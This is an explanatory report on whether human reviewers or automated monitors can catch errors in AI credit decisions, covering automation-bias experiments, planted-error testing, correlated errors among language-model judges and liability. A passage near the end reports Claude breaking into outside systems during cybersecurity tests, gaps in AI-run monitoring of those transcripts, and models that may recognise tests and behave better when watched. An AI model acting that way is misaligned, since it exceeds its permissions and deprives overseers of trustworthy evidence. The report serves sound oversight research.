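The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, but its bias still affected their choices. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them favoured neither. The generic AI moved choices towards men and further towards Germans. The report's summary describes a new bias against women, but its detailed analysis finds one only among male professionals. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but German professionals still preferred German applicants. Even a weak influence can do harm if it always pushes the same way. If a biased grade changes 5% of 10,000 close decisions, 500 applicants get a different decision.

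The experiment tested how well people judge applicants from six facts. Noticing from the documents that a model had misread a payslip is probably an easier task, and the experiment did not test it. Everyone who had an AI also saw how it graded each characteristic, so the results cannot show whether such explanations help.

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and one said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They wanted guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They believed they could judge individual situations better than an AI, but the results of the experiment do not support this. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the profession,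 but their remarks suggest that some reviewers would let a discriminatory recommendation through because they thought it suited the bank.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green questioned whether laws should rely on human reviewers. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, 20 restricted solely automated decisions (as Article 22 of the GDPR does), 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

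Green argues that human oversight policies have little basis in evidence, because most research finds that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Police officers in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, typically to detain more people, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithms' recommendations did not reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

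The second part of the critique is that a reviewer who cannot catch errors makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can then praise the algorithm when it works and blame the employee when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a poor investigation but also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A bank could likewise blame the employee whose name is on a loan refusal.

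Green's evidence dates from 2021 or earlier and comes largely from the public sector. In one exception, staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular decision. The critique therefore applies to the lender's file reviewers but not directly to a credit committee that sets limits. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) had similar concerns and advised regulators to test human oversight and not to rely on it where it fails to prevent harm.

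### Following wrong advice

The AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which can produce two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert. Most of the recent experiments measure errors of commission, which are easier to set up.

How much wrong AI suggestions mislead reviewers varies a great deal. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

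*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's estimate. They changed their minds about whether a sample was above or below a 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments with AI. The AI's advice corrected an error in 29 of those cases and led the expert to abandon a correct judgement in the other 38, which were about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, it made their new estimates less accurate.

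The 7% is not directly comparable with the mammogram results, because it includes cases in which the AI was right. Still, having the experts decide first may have helped. Green cites earlier studies in which people worked better with algorithms after making a preliminary decision. This supports the EDPS's suggestion that reviewers record their own verdict first, although they would then have to assess the whole file themselves.

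*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 3.9% to 9.0%, depending on the group. It measured only errors of commission. Errors of omission may matter more for the imaginary lender, because its staff read few of the 49,500 files that the monitor does not flag.

### Workload and rare errors

Reviewers also let errors through because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A bank creates the same incentive if it lets staff approve a refusal with one click but requires a written justification to reverse it. According to *Risks and Controls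 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated requests for approval can wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss, because people who see few problems stop expecting them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, even though they knew in advance how common these were.

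Adding more reviewers and taking a majority vote made error detection worse. If each person has a 49% chance of spotting an error, a majority vote among three has only about a 48.5% chance. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern with votes among up to seven students. A lender that wanted a second opinion on refusals would do better to let either reviewer stop one, though this would raise more false alarms, and the two may well still overlook the same files.

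Epping and colleagues tried to reduce the misses in a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial image-labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned immediately whether they had got those right. When cancerous cells made up 20% of both the known-answer images and the other images, participants individually missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. Raising the share in the known-answer images to 50% reduced the misses but increased the false alarms.

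The best results came from asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers averaged nine people's estimates and used the known answers to correct for their tendency to guess too low. This cut the miss rate to about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes, with false alarms at about 3%. People can therefore be good at finding rare problems, but getting nine opinions on each of the lender's 500 flagged files would take 47 reviewers instead of five or six.

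### Reviewers who improved the outcome

In an October 2026 experiment, people repaired a good share of an AI agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent produced code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, in two the checks failed visibly, and in two the code was correct.

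Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result, and all 71 would have remained without them. The share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. Every participant saw those results, so there was no comparison group, and practice may explain part of the improvement. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

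Participants missed the other 43 defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) the participant was confident or very confident that the code met all the requirements. A firm therefore cannot find its weak reviewers by asking them how confident they are. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair itself.

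A visible failure made participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a lender can't rely on one visible failure to keep its reviewers alert.

### What an override rate can show

Firms usually have no record of the errors their reviewers missed, so they look at how often the reviewers override the system. That rate is as ambiguous as the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén. Suppose the lender's staff review 1,000 refusals and correctly reverse ten, an override rate of 1%. If 12 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the staff caught most of the errors, and the rate is low because the credit model is good. If 100 were wrong, the staff missed 90 and may have been rubber-stamping the model's decisions.

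A high override rate is no easier to interpret. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against the AI's strongest recommendations about 45% of the time, so they weren't rubber-stamping them. A supervisor who treated frequent overrides as proof of meaningful oversight would have rated these professionals highly, even though they would have earned more by following the AI.

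The lender can tell these situations apart by planting errors, much as airport screening uses fictional threats. It takes an old application whose correct outcome it knows and changes one thing, for example entering the income from the wrong line of the payslip, so that the credit model refuses the loan. It then puts the file in a reviewer's queue without revealing that it is a test, and makes sure that no refusal letter is sent. If it plants 50 such refusals, the careful staff in the example would reverse about 42 and the others about five. The lender should also include refusals that it knows are right, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score. It needs more planted files if it wants a more precise answer.

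The planted errors should resemble real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests AI reviewers, shows how to do this with financial documents by planting a single wrong figure in summaries of company results. The wrong figure might come from an earlier period, belong to another company or have two digits swapped. A hurried analyst might make any of these mistakes, and the true figure is on record.

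The blood cell experiment suggests that planting errors can change how reviewers work. If reviewers learn the results and find that errors are common among the planted files, they will probably expect more errors and catch more of them. This is good for applicants, but a lender that tests its reviewers heavily for one month may overestimate how well they do in the other eleven. It could avoid this by planting a few errors all year round.

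The method also works only where the right answer is known. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about what the unbiased outcome would have been in questions of discrimination and fairness. It concludes that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias affected a reviewer. The lender can plant a misread payslip, but it will struggle to plant a refusal that gives too little weight to an applicant's illness unless its experts agree on how much weight the illness deserved.

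### From poor reviewers to machine reviewers

To show that a monitor reviews better than human reviewers, a firm has to give both the same files. A 51% miss rate on images of blood cells cannot be compared with a language model's miss rate on loan applications, so such results do not by themselves show that machines should do the reviewing.

The Joint Research Centre compared people and machines on the same applicants, and the machines' choices were better. But those machines were the systems under review, and a monitor trained on the same data might have repeated their mistakes. Reviewers who are less accurate than a credit model overall can still be useful if they catch some of its errors.

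Combining AI flagging with ordinary human review may also work better than either alone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of food assistance payments in the United States. When AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors and people checked only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target. Adding ordinary human review raised that to 25. When the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions reached the target without ordinary review and 27 with it. These results depend on assumptions, including that people correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, but the difference is plausible because ordinary review can find errors in cases the AI did not flag.

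Green does not recommend handing the job to machines either. Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that people must override it often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Green would also require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A private lender would not seek public approval for its credit model, but it could require the same evidence from its own staff. It might then automate only simple loans.

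Even if a fair comparison showed that the monitor was more accurate than human reviewers, the lender would still need appeals, accountability and, for high-risk systems, human overseers. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. That may be right, but the lender would have to test it, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were also confident of their judgement.

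### Training, time and authority

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these experiments tested people under poor conditions. The students who sorted blood cells got no feedback during the main test, and the bankers had never seen the AI before. A bank can train its reviewers on its own products and show them which of their past decisions were wrong. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal subconscious bias.

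The EDPS notes that people may also hesitate to use their authority to override a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right. A bank could address this by judging reviewers on whether their reasons were sound at the time, and by not punishing them when a borrower they approved defaults.

Green accepts that better design and training can help but doubts that they can solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Firms also tend to adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask people to spot the algorithms' mistakes, which is often harder than making the original decision.

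How much the lender can improve its reviewers' conditions also depends on how many files it gives them. Doubling the review time from five minutes to ten per file would require five or six more people for the 500 flagged files, but 521 more for all 50,000 decisions.

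## How well automated monitors catch errors, and how to test a replacement

Language models that judge other models' work tend to grade it too generously, and they often make the same mistakes they are supposed to catch. Researchers have measured both problems, partly on financial tasks, but they used exam questions, job applications and analysts' assignments rather than loan refusals. A lender that wants to replace its reviewers with a monitor therefore has to run its own test.

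### AI judges of financial work

*FrontierFinance* (2026) tests AI agents on long assignments like those finance professionals do at a computer. Human experts and a language model both graded the results. The model consistently gave AI-generated work higher marks than the experts did, even when it had a detailed rubric listing what a good answer should contain. The rubric did raise the correlation between the model's marks and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The study left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of part of the analysis because it showed significant bias when judging its own work.

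At a correlation of 0.62, the judge's marks account for about 38% of the variation in the experts' marks. That may be enough to compare two products on average, but a lender needs a verdict on each refusal. Generous marking is also a particular problem in a monitor, because every bad refusal it passes goes out. Raising the pass mark would fix this only if the judge were equally generous on every file. AI companies have released stronger models since that study, and a judge built on one of them may well do better.

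Agreement among human reviewers does not by itself show that an automated judge is accurate. For *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), three finance professionals checked a random 10% of the cases that language models had judged in each of 21 tasks. The paper measures agreement between the professionals with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It reports values from 0.64 to 0.84 and concludes that its AI judges replicate expert audits effectively. But the professionals could all agree that a judge was wrong, so these values are better evidence that the tasks have fairly clear answers than that the AI judges find those answers.

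*FinTradeBench* (2026) warns that plausible wording can hide a wrong figure in finance. Its judge therefore checks answers against the evidence available at the time, and the researchers compared a frozen version of the judge with blinded human ratings. A lender's monitor needs similar access to evidence. If it reads only the credit model's explanation that an income of €2,400 is too low, it can check the logic but cannot detect that the payslip shows €4,200.

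Ordinary software can do the arithmetic. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of the field, suggests giving an AI judge tools to recompute totals, which could expose mistakes that people or a model working from the text alone might miss.

Other researchers are more cautious about replacing experts. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), a set of finance tests for language models, uses an AI judge as a "scalable compromise" rather than a complete substitute for expert marking. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends that financial firms calibrate judges against human ratings in high-risk uses and have experts recheck them periodically. It also recommends fixed versions, documented prompts and, where possible, several different judges.

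### What the alerts catch and miss

Suppose that 250 (0.5%) of the imaginary lender's 50,000 daily decisions are wrong, and that its monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The monitor flags 200 of the wrong decisions and 995 of the 49,750 correct ones, so staff receive 1,195 alerts a day and do not see the other 50 errors. Suppose also that staff correct 70% of the errors they see and spend five minutes on each file.

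| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors left | Correct decisions the monitor reverses | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 175 | 75 | 0 | 4,167 hours |
| People review the alerts | 140 | 110 | 0 | About 100 hours |
| The monitor reverses every decision it flags | 200 | 50 | 995 | None |

Reviewing only the alerts instead of every file saves more than 4,000 hours a day but leaves 35 more errors uncorrected. This comparison probably overstates how many errors full review catches, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. About one alert in six is a real error, but only one file in 200 is wrong. If staff caught less than 56% of errors during full review, they would correct fewer than the 140 they correct by reviewing only the alerts.

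The last row of the table shows why a monitor that works well alongside human review can be a poor replacement for it. Acting alone, the monitor corrects the most errors but creates 995 new ones, including loans to people who may be unable to repay them. Its false alarm rate would have to be 0.1% to reduce the new errors to about 50.

Improving the credit model makes the alerts less useful. If only 0.1% of decisions were wrong, the monitor would flag 40 real errors and 999 correct decisions, and staff would have to review roughly 26 alerts for each error they found. They might reasonably come to expect every alert to be false.

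Spending another 100 hours a day reviewing a sample of the 48,805 unflagged files would find only about one more error, so sampling catches few of the errors the monitor misses. A second monitor looks like a better way to find the other 50 errors, provided it doesn't miss the same ones.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 examined how much different language models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

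On the first leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

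Buying models from two vendors gives little assurance that they will make different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Some of the models also marked the others' answers. A marking model counted a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself. A lender that upgrades its credit model but keeps an old monitor might therefore see more false alarms even though the decisions have improved.

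When models make the same errors, several firms can also wrongly reject the same applicant. In a simulation of hiring, each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap overstates the harm. Still, if one lender's software wrongly refuses a borrower, the next lender's may do the same.

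*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured resemblance separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of that could reflect accuracy, since good models resemble other good models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, 51%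 to 41%.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warn that this could make models used as judges more biased and weaken juries of several voting models.

Both studies have limits. They measure overlap mainly on multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same plausible wrong option. Some of the overlap among the best models may come from faulty answer keys, because models that agreed on the right answer would then count as sharing an error. The models tested are now old, and higher accuracy alone would reduce the number of errors that newer models share. But the trend gives a lender no reason to assume that two newer models will fail on different files.

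### What a second monitor adds

Suppose the lender adds a second monitor that also misses 20% of errors. If the two monitors' misses are independent, 4% of errors (20% of 20%) get past both. If their misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is m² + r × m × (1 − m), where m is each monitor's miss rate and r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, that share is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%.

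The first monitor alone misses 50 of 250 errors. An independent second monitor would reduce that to 10, but the correlated one leaves 30. The correlated monitor also raises false alarms. If these overlap with the first monitor's false alarms to the same degree as the misses do, staff have about 508 more alerts to read, of which 20 are real errors. They spend 42 hours on these alerts and correct 14 errors, or three hours per correction, compared with about 43 minutes for the first monitor's alerts.

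The 60% from Kim and colleagues cannot serve as the correlation here. It shows how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong, and the lender needs to know how often both monitors miss an error in the first place. Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency, which fits the lender's case better:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

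A lender can measure how far two monitors agree beyond chance by testing both on files with planted errors. Suppose each monitor catches 800 of 1,000 such files. Both catch the same 720 and both miss the same 120, so they agree on 840, or 84%. Two independent monitors with these miss rates would agree on 68%. The observed agreement is 16 percentage points above that, out of a possible 32, which gives a score of 0.5. This score equals the correlation between the monitors' misses when both have the same miss rate, as they do here.

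A cruder check can add as much as a second language model if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a program recalculates income from the payslips and catches only 40% of errors, but does so independently of the first monitor, which misses 20%. Together they miss 12% of errors (20% of 60%), the same share as two much better but correlated monitors. The program would probably also cost less to run and be easier to explain to a supervisor.

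### Designing the replacement test

The lender gives its reviewers and the monitor the same planted errors, mixed in with ordinary files. The people who run the test should not have built the monitor, and they need enough standing to stop it from replacing the reviewers, as effective challenge requires.

The lender should count false alarms as well as misses, and test the monitor in the role it will have. If staff will still read the alerts, the lender should measure how many errors remain after their review.

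The test costs least if the lender runs it before the reviewers leave. While 521 people still read all 50,000 files each day, the lender can plant about 50 errors a day among them and have 1,000 results in 20 working days. This raises the share of wrong files only from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the reviewers work under nearly normal conditions. Afterwards, the lender would have to pay people to read about 200 files for each planted error, which would take nearly 17,000 hours for 1,000 errors.

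No test can show that an automated monitor and human reviewers have exactly the same miss rate. The lender instead chooses a margin, the largest increase in the miss rate it would accept, and uses a non-inferiority test to check whether the monitor stays within it. The lender has to write down the margin before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the monitor has already met.

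Suppose reviewers and monitor both miss 20% of the planted errors, and the lender chooses a margin of five percentage points. It accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a monitor that is really five points worse (the one-sided significance level) and wants an 80% chance of approving one that is really as good (the power). These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for two independent samples:

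errors per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,004

Both arms of the comparison, the reviewers and the monitor, get the same files, so the lender needs 1,004 planted errors in total. It could use fewer if the reviewers and the monitor tend to miss errors in the same files, but it won't know that in advance. It would need about 1,317 if both missed 30% of the errors, as the reviewers did in the earlier example.

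| Margin | Planted errors needed | Extra missed errors the margin allows, out of 250 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 251 | 25 |
| 5 points | 1,004 | 12 or 13 |
| 2 points | 6,272 | 5 |

A five-point margin could let through more than 3,000 extra errors over 250 working days. Deciding whether that is acceptable takes judgment as well as statistics, so the head of lending should have to justify the margin to the board, ideally with an estimate of how much a wrong refusal harms an applicant.

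A monitor can fail the test even if its miss rate is close to the reviewers' rate. Suppose the reviewers miss 201 of the 1,004 errors and the monitor misses 221, a difference of two percentage points. With samples of this size, the upper limit of the plausible difference under the formula's method is about 5.6 points, so the test has not shown that the monitor stays within the margin. The lender can plant more errors if its plan allowed for that from the start, but it shouldn't keep adding files until the monitor passes.

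**Results by customer group.** A monitor's average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If self-employed applicants account for 10% of the planted errors, a monitor could miss 47% of theirs and 17% of everyone else's and still average 20%. About 100 errors would reveal a gap that large, but not a gap of five points. Applying the five-point margin to each of five groups would take about 5,020 planted errors. A lender that can't plant that many could concentrate on the groups that its credit model has treated badly before.

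The lender should also run the monitor in parallel with its reviewers on real applications for several weeks, because planted errors can only imitate real ones. During this period, the lender records the monitor's verdicts, but the reviewers still make the decisions. Experienced staff then settle the cases where the two disagree. A supervised trial could serve the same purpose.

Disagreements between reviewers and the monitor do not reveal the errors that both missed. A common way to estimate how many they missed is to estimate the total number of errors, then subtract those found. The total is estimated by multiplying the number each side caught and dividing by the number both caught. Suppose the files contain 250 errors, of which reviewers catch 175, the monitor catches 200 and both catch 140. The estimate is 175 × 200 ÷ 140, or the correct 250. But this method assumes that the two sides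 catch errors independently. If their catches had a correlation of 0.5, the overlap would be about 163 and the estimate only 215. Together they would have found 212 errors, so the lender would conclude that both had missed three, when the true number was 38. Experienced staff therefore also have to read a random sample of the files that both sides passed.

A passing result applies only to the version of the monitor tested, the instructions it was given, and the version of the credit model it checked, so each model change calls for a new test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audits eight models used as judges from two families, one with models of different sizes and the other with successive versions. It examines their accuracy, whether swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict, how far the judges' errors correlate, and how the surrounding software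 handles replies it cannot read.

A lender could easily overlook how its program handles unreadable replies. Suppose that after an update the monitor starts writing "probably acceptable" instead of "pass" or "flag". If the program counts unrecognised replies as passes, the monitor has stopped working, and nobody gets an error message.

The lender can retest the monitor on the stored files without using reviewers' time. It should replace some of the planted errors each time, or developers may end up tuning the monitor to that set. If the credit model changes, the lender has to reconsider which errors to plant, because a new model may make different mistakes.

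### Errors that nobody thought to plant

The test measures how well a monitor catches the kinds of error that the test's designers thought of. A monitor could catch every misread payslip and swapped digit and still miss every case where a credit bureau had merged the records of two people with the same name. If nobody planted such a case, the test would not reveal this weakness. Parallel running helps only if the problem occurs during that period and somebody recognises it.

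Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a gap of this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident.

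The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe. Finding all four is limited evidence that the search is reliable, because one that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding them. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, and models from the same company are more likely to share blind spots.

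Outsiders may think of errors that a firm's own staff would not. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether Anthropic had good grounds for calling the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal use of its models and how it evaluates the automated part of that monitoring.

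Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For the same reason, a bank's supervisor could ask to see the specific errors a monitor missed as well as its average scores.

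The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An outside reviewer of a lender's monitor should have better terms, including the right to choose files at random and plant errors that the lender has not seen. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of an earlier Anthropic report and explained how its two reviews differed. A similar comparison would suit a bank that changes its monitor after a reviewer's first findings.

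An AI agent may also behave better during a test than at work if it recognises the test. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that some newer models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A credit model that only calculates a score cannot change its behaviour when it is being watched, but for agents that handle whole applications, a lender should make the planted cases as hard as possible to tell from real ones.

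## Who answers when an automated monitor fails

An automated monitor can pass a careful test and still fail a year later, because borrowers and the economy change. A supervisor can usually hold the lender responsible for the failure. Applicants wrongly refused credit are in a much weaker position, because few of them will learn of the mistake and EU product liability law does not cover purely financial losses.

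Suppose it is 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, and the imaginary lender has bought its credit model from one company and its monitor from another. The model was trained on data from years when warehouse workers on fixed-term contracts often failed to repay. Logistics companies have since moved experienced staff onto such contracts, and these borrowers repay as reliably as others. The model still treats them as risky, a problem the FSB calls model drift. The monitor was trained on data from the same years, so it approves the refusals. For three months the lender wrongly refuses an extra 100 applicants a day, about 6,300 people, until a loan broker notices that other banks are accepting them.

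### What each party owes

| Party | To the supervisor | To the refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Responsibility for the decisions, and a report if it learns of a risk to fundamental rights | Human intervention and an explanation on request, plus any compensation under the GDPR or national law |
| Responsible manager | In the UK, reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Usually nothing directly |
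| Staff on duty | Truthful answers about what they saw and did | Careful work on the files that reach them |
| Model's provider | A design and instructions that let people oversee the model | Rarely anything for a purely financial loss |
| Monitor's vendor | The same, if the monitor counts as high-risk | Rarely anything for a purely financial loss |

In the FSB's draft, financial institutions remain accountable for the results of AI they did not build, even though they often know little about its training data or how the vendor uses their data.

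The manager's position depends on what a reasonable person would have looked for. The lender normally refuses 10,000 of its 50,000 applicants a day, so the 100 extra refusals raise the overall rate only from 20% to 20.2%. Nobody would worry about that in a monthly report. But if 400 of the day's applicants are warehouse workers on fixed-term contracts, and the lender used to refuse 100 of them and now refuses 200, their refusal rate has doubled from 25% to 50%. A manager who never asked for figures by type of employment would have to explain why.

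The staff on duty read the 500 files that the monitor flagged, but the wrong refusals were not among them. The staff probably had no duty to do more, unless they had another reason to suspect a problem. The AI Act required the lender to give them training, authority and support.

The model provider's responsibility depends largely on its instructions for use. If the provider instructed the lender to recheck the model when employment patterns changed, the lender should have done so. If the instructions did not mention drift, the provider may have failed to give overseers what they needed to understand the model's limitations. The monitor's vendor could have similar duties, because a monitor that judges refusals is probably high-risk, but the contract will determine most of its obligations to the lender. Supervisors usually have to deal with such vendors through the lender, although the FSB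 notes that authorities in some countries directly oversee outside suppliers they have designated as critical.

### Why nobody intervened

The lender might have discovered the monitor's weakness before buying it if the vendor had shared its test data. The FSB suggests that contracts give financial institutions rights to information, access and audit. If a vendor still does not provide enough information, the institution can test the product more before launch, begin with low-risk uses, or add human oversight, at least temporarily. If these controls do not reduce the risk enough, it may decide not to use the product. A lender that wants a monitor because reviewers are expensive loses much of the saving if it adds human oversight, so it has a financial reason to accept limited evidence.

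A certificate is a poor substitute for test data. An independent auditor can certify a company's management of AI under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the FSB, EthicAI objects that the audit certifies the management system without testing whether the oversight of a specific model works. EthicAI sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter checks, but the objection is sound, because the monitor's vendor could have kept its certificate throughout the three months.

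The lender can also ask for warranties and an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses). These would help the lender pay a fine or settlement, where the law allows, but would give the applicants no claim of their own.

The problem is worse if one company supplies both the model and the monitor. It may train them on the same data, as in this example, and it has little commercial reason to tell a customer that the monitor is missing the model's mistakes. A lender that loses confidence in the company has to replace both at once. The FSB recommends exit strategies for high-risk uses, such as another provider or a return to manual work. A lender that plans to switch to a second vendor should check whether that vendor's product runs on the same underlying model.

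Finally, suppose the lender's own dashboard did raise an alert in the third week about refusals of warehouse workers. The log shows that an employee closed it eleven minutes later, but not why. The employee may have telephoned the vendor and received a wrong but plausible answer, which would point to the vendor, or may have had forty alerts to clear that morning, which would point to the lender's staffing. The log doesn't show which happened. When the FCA reviewed six British challenger banks in 2021, it found a similar problem, with inconsistent or inadequate reasons given for dismissing transaction alerts.

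### Starling Bank

One of those six banks, Starling, had a monitor that failed for five and a half years. Starling is a branchless bank run through a smartphone app. British banks must not deal with people under financial sanctions, so Starling used software to compare its customers with the government's list.

According to the FCA's penalty notice of September 2024, a wrong setting dating from July 2017 made the software check individual customers only against listed people with UK citizenship or residency. Those people accounted for 39 of the 3,088 entries.

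In January 2023, Starling's compliance and risk staff began a full review of sanctions screening and found that the software had raised no alerts about individual customers for seven months. After correcting the faulty setting, Starling screened all 3.5 million active customers again in two weeks and got about 48,000 alerts. At least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account.

A weekly count of alerts would probably have exposed the fault much sooner, but Starling produced no reports on alert volumes. It also had no formal method for testing the software and no record that anyone had tested it. In 2021 an outside consultancy had told Starling that its compliance staff were not checking the screening often enough.

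The FCA had noticed the narrow screening too. In March 2021 it wrote to Starling that the bank in practice screened customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although its policy promised to use British, EU, UN and American lists. The FCA added that Starling had given limited reasons for accepting the risk. The setting did not change for almost two more years. This casts doubt on the idea that an informed outsider is enough to catch a faulty monitor, because a description of what the software covers can be mistaken for a policy choice until someone tests the software.

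The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 after a 30% discount for settling, and its notice penalised no one else. Part of the fine was for a separate breach: Starling had accepted a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers in September 2021, then opened 54,359 such accounts. On the screening failure, the FCA argued that the bank had not taken reasonable care to organise its controls, so it did not matter that software had made the error.

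### Merrill Lynch

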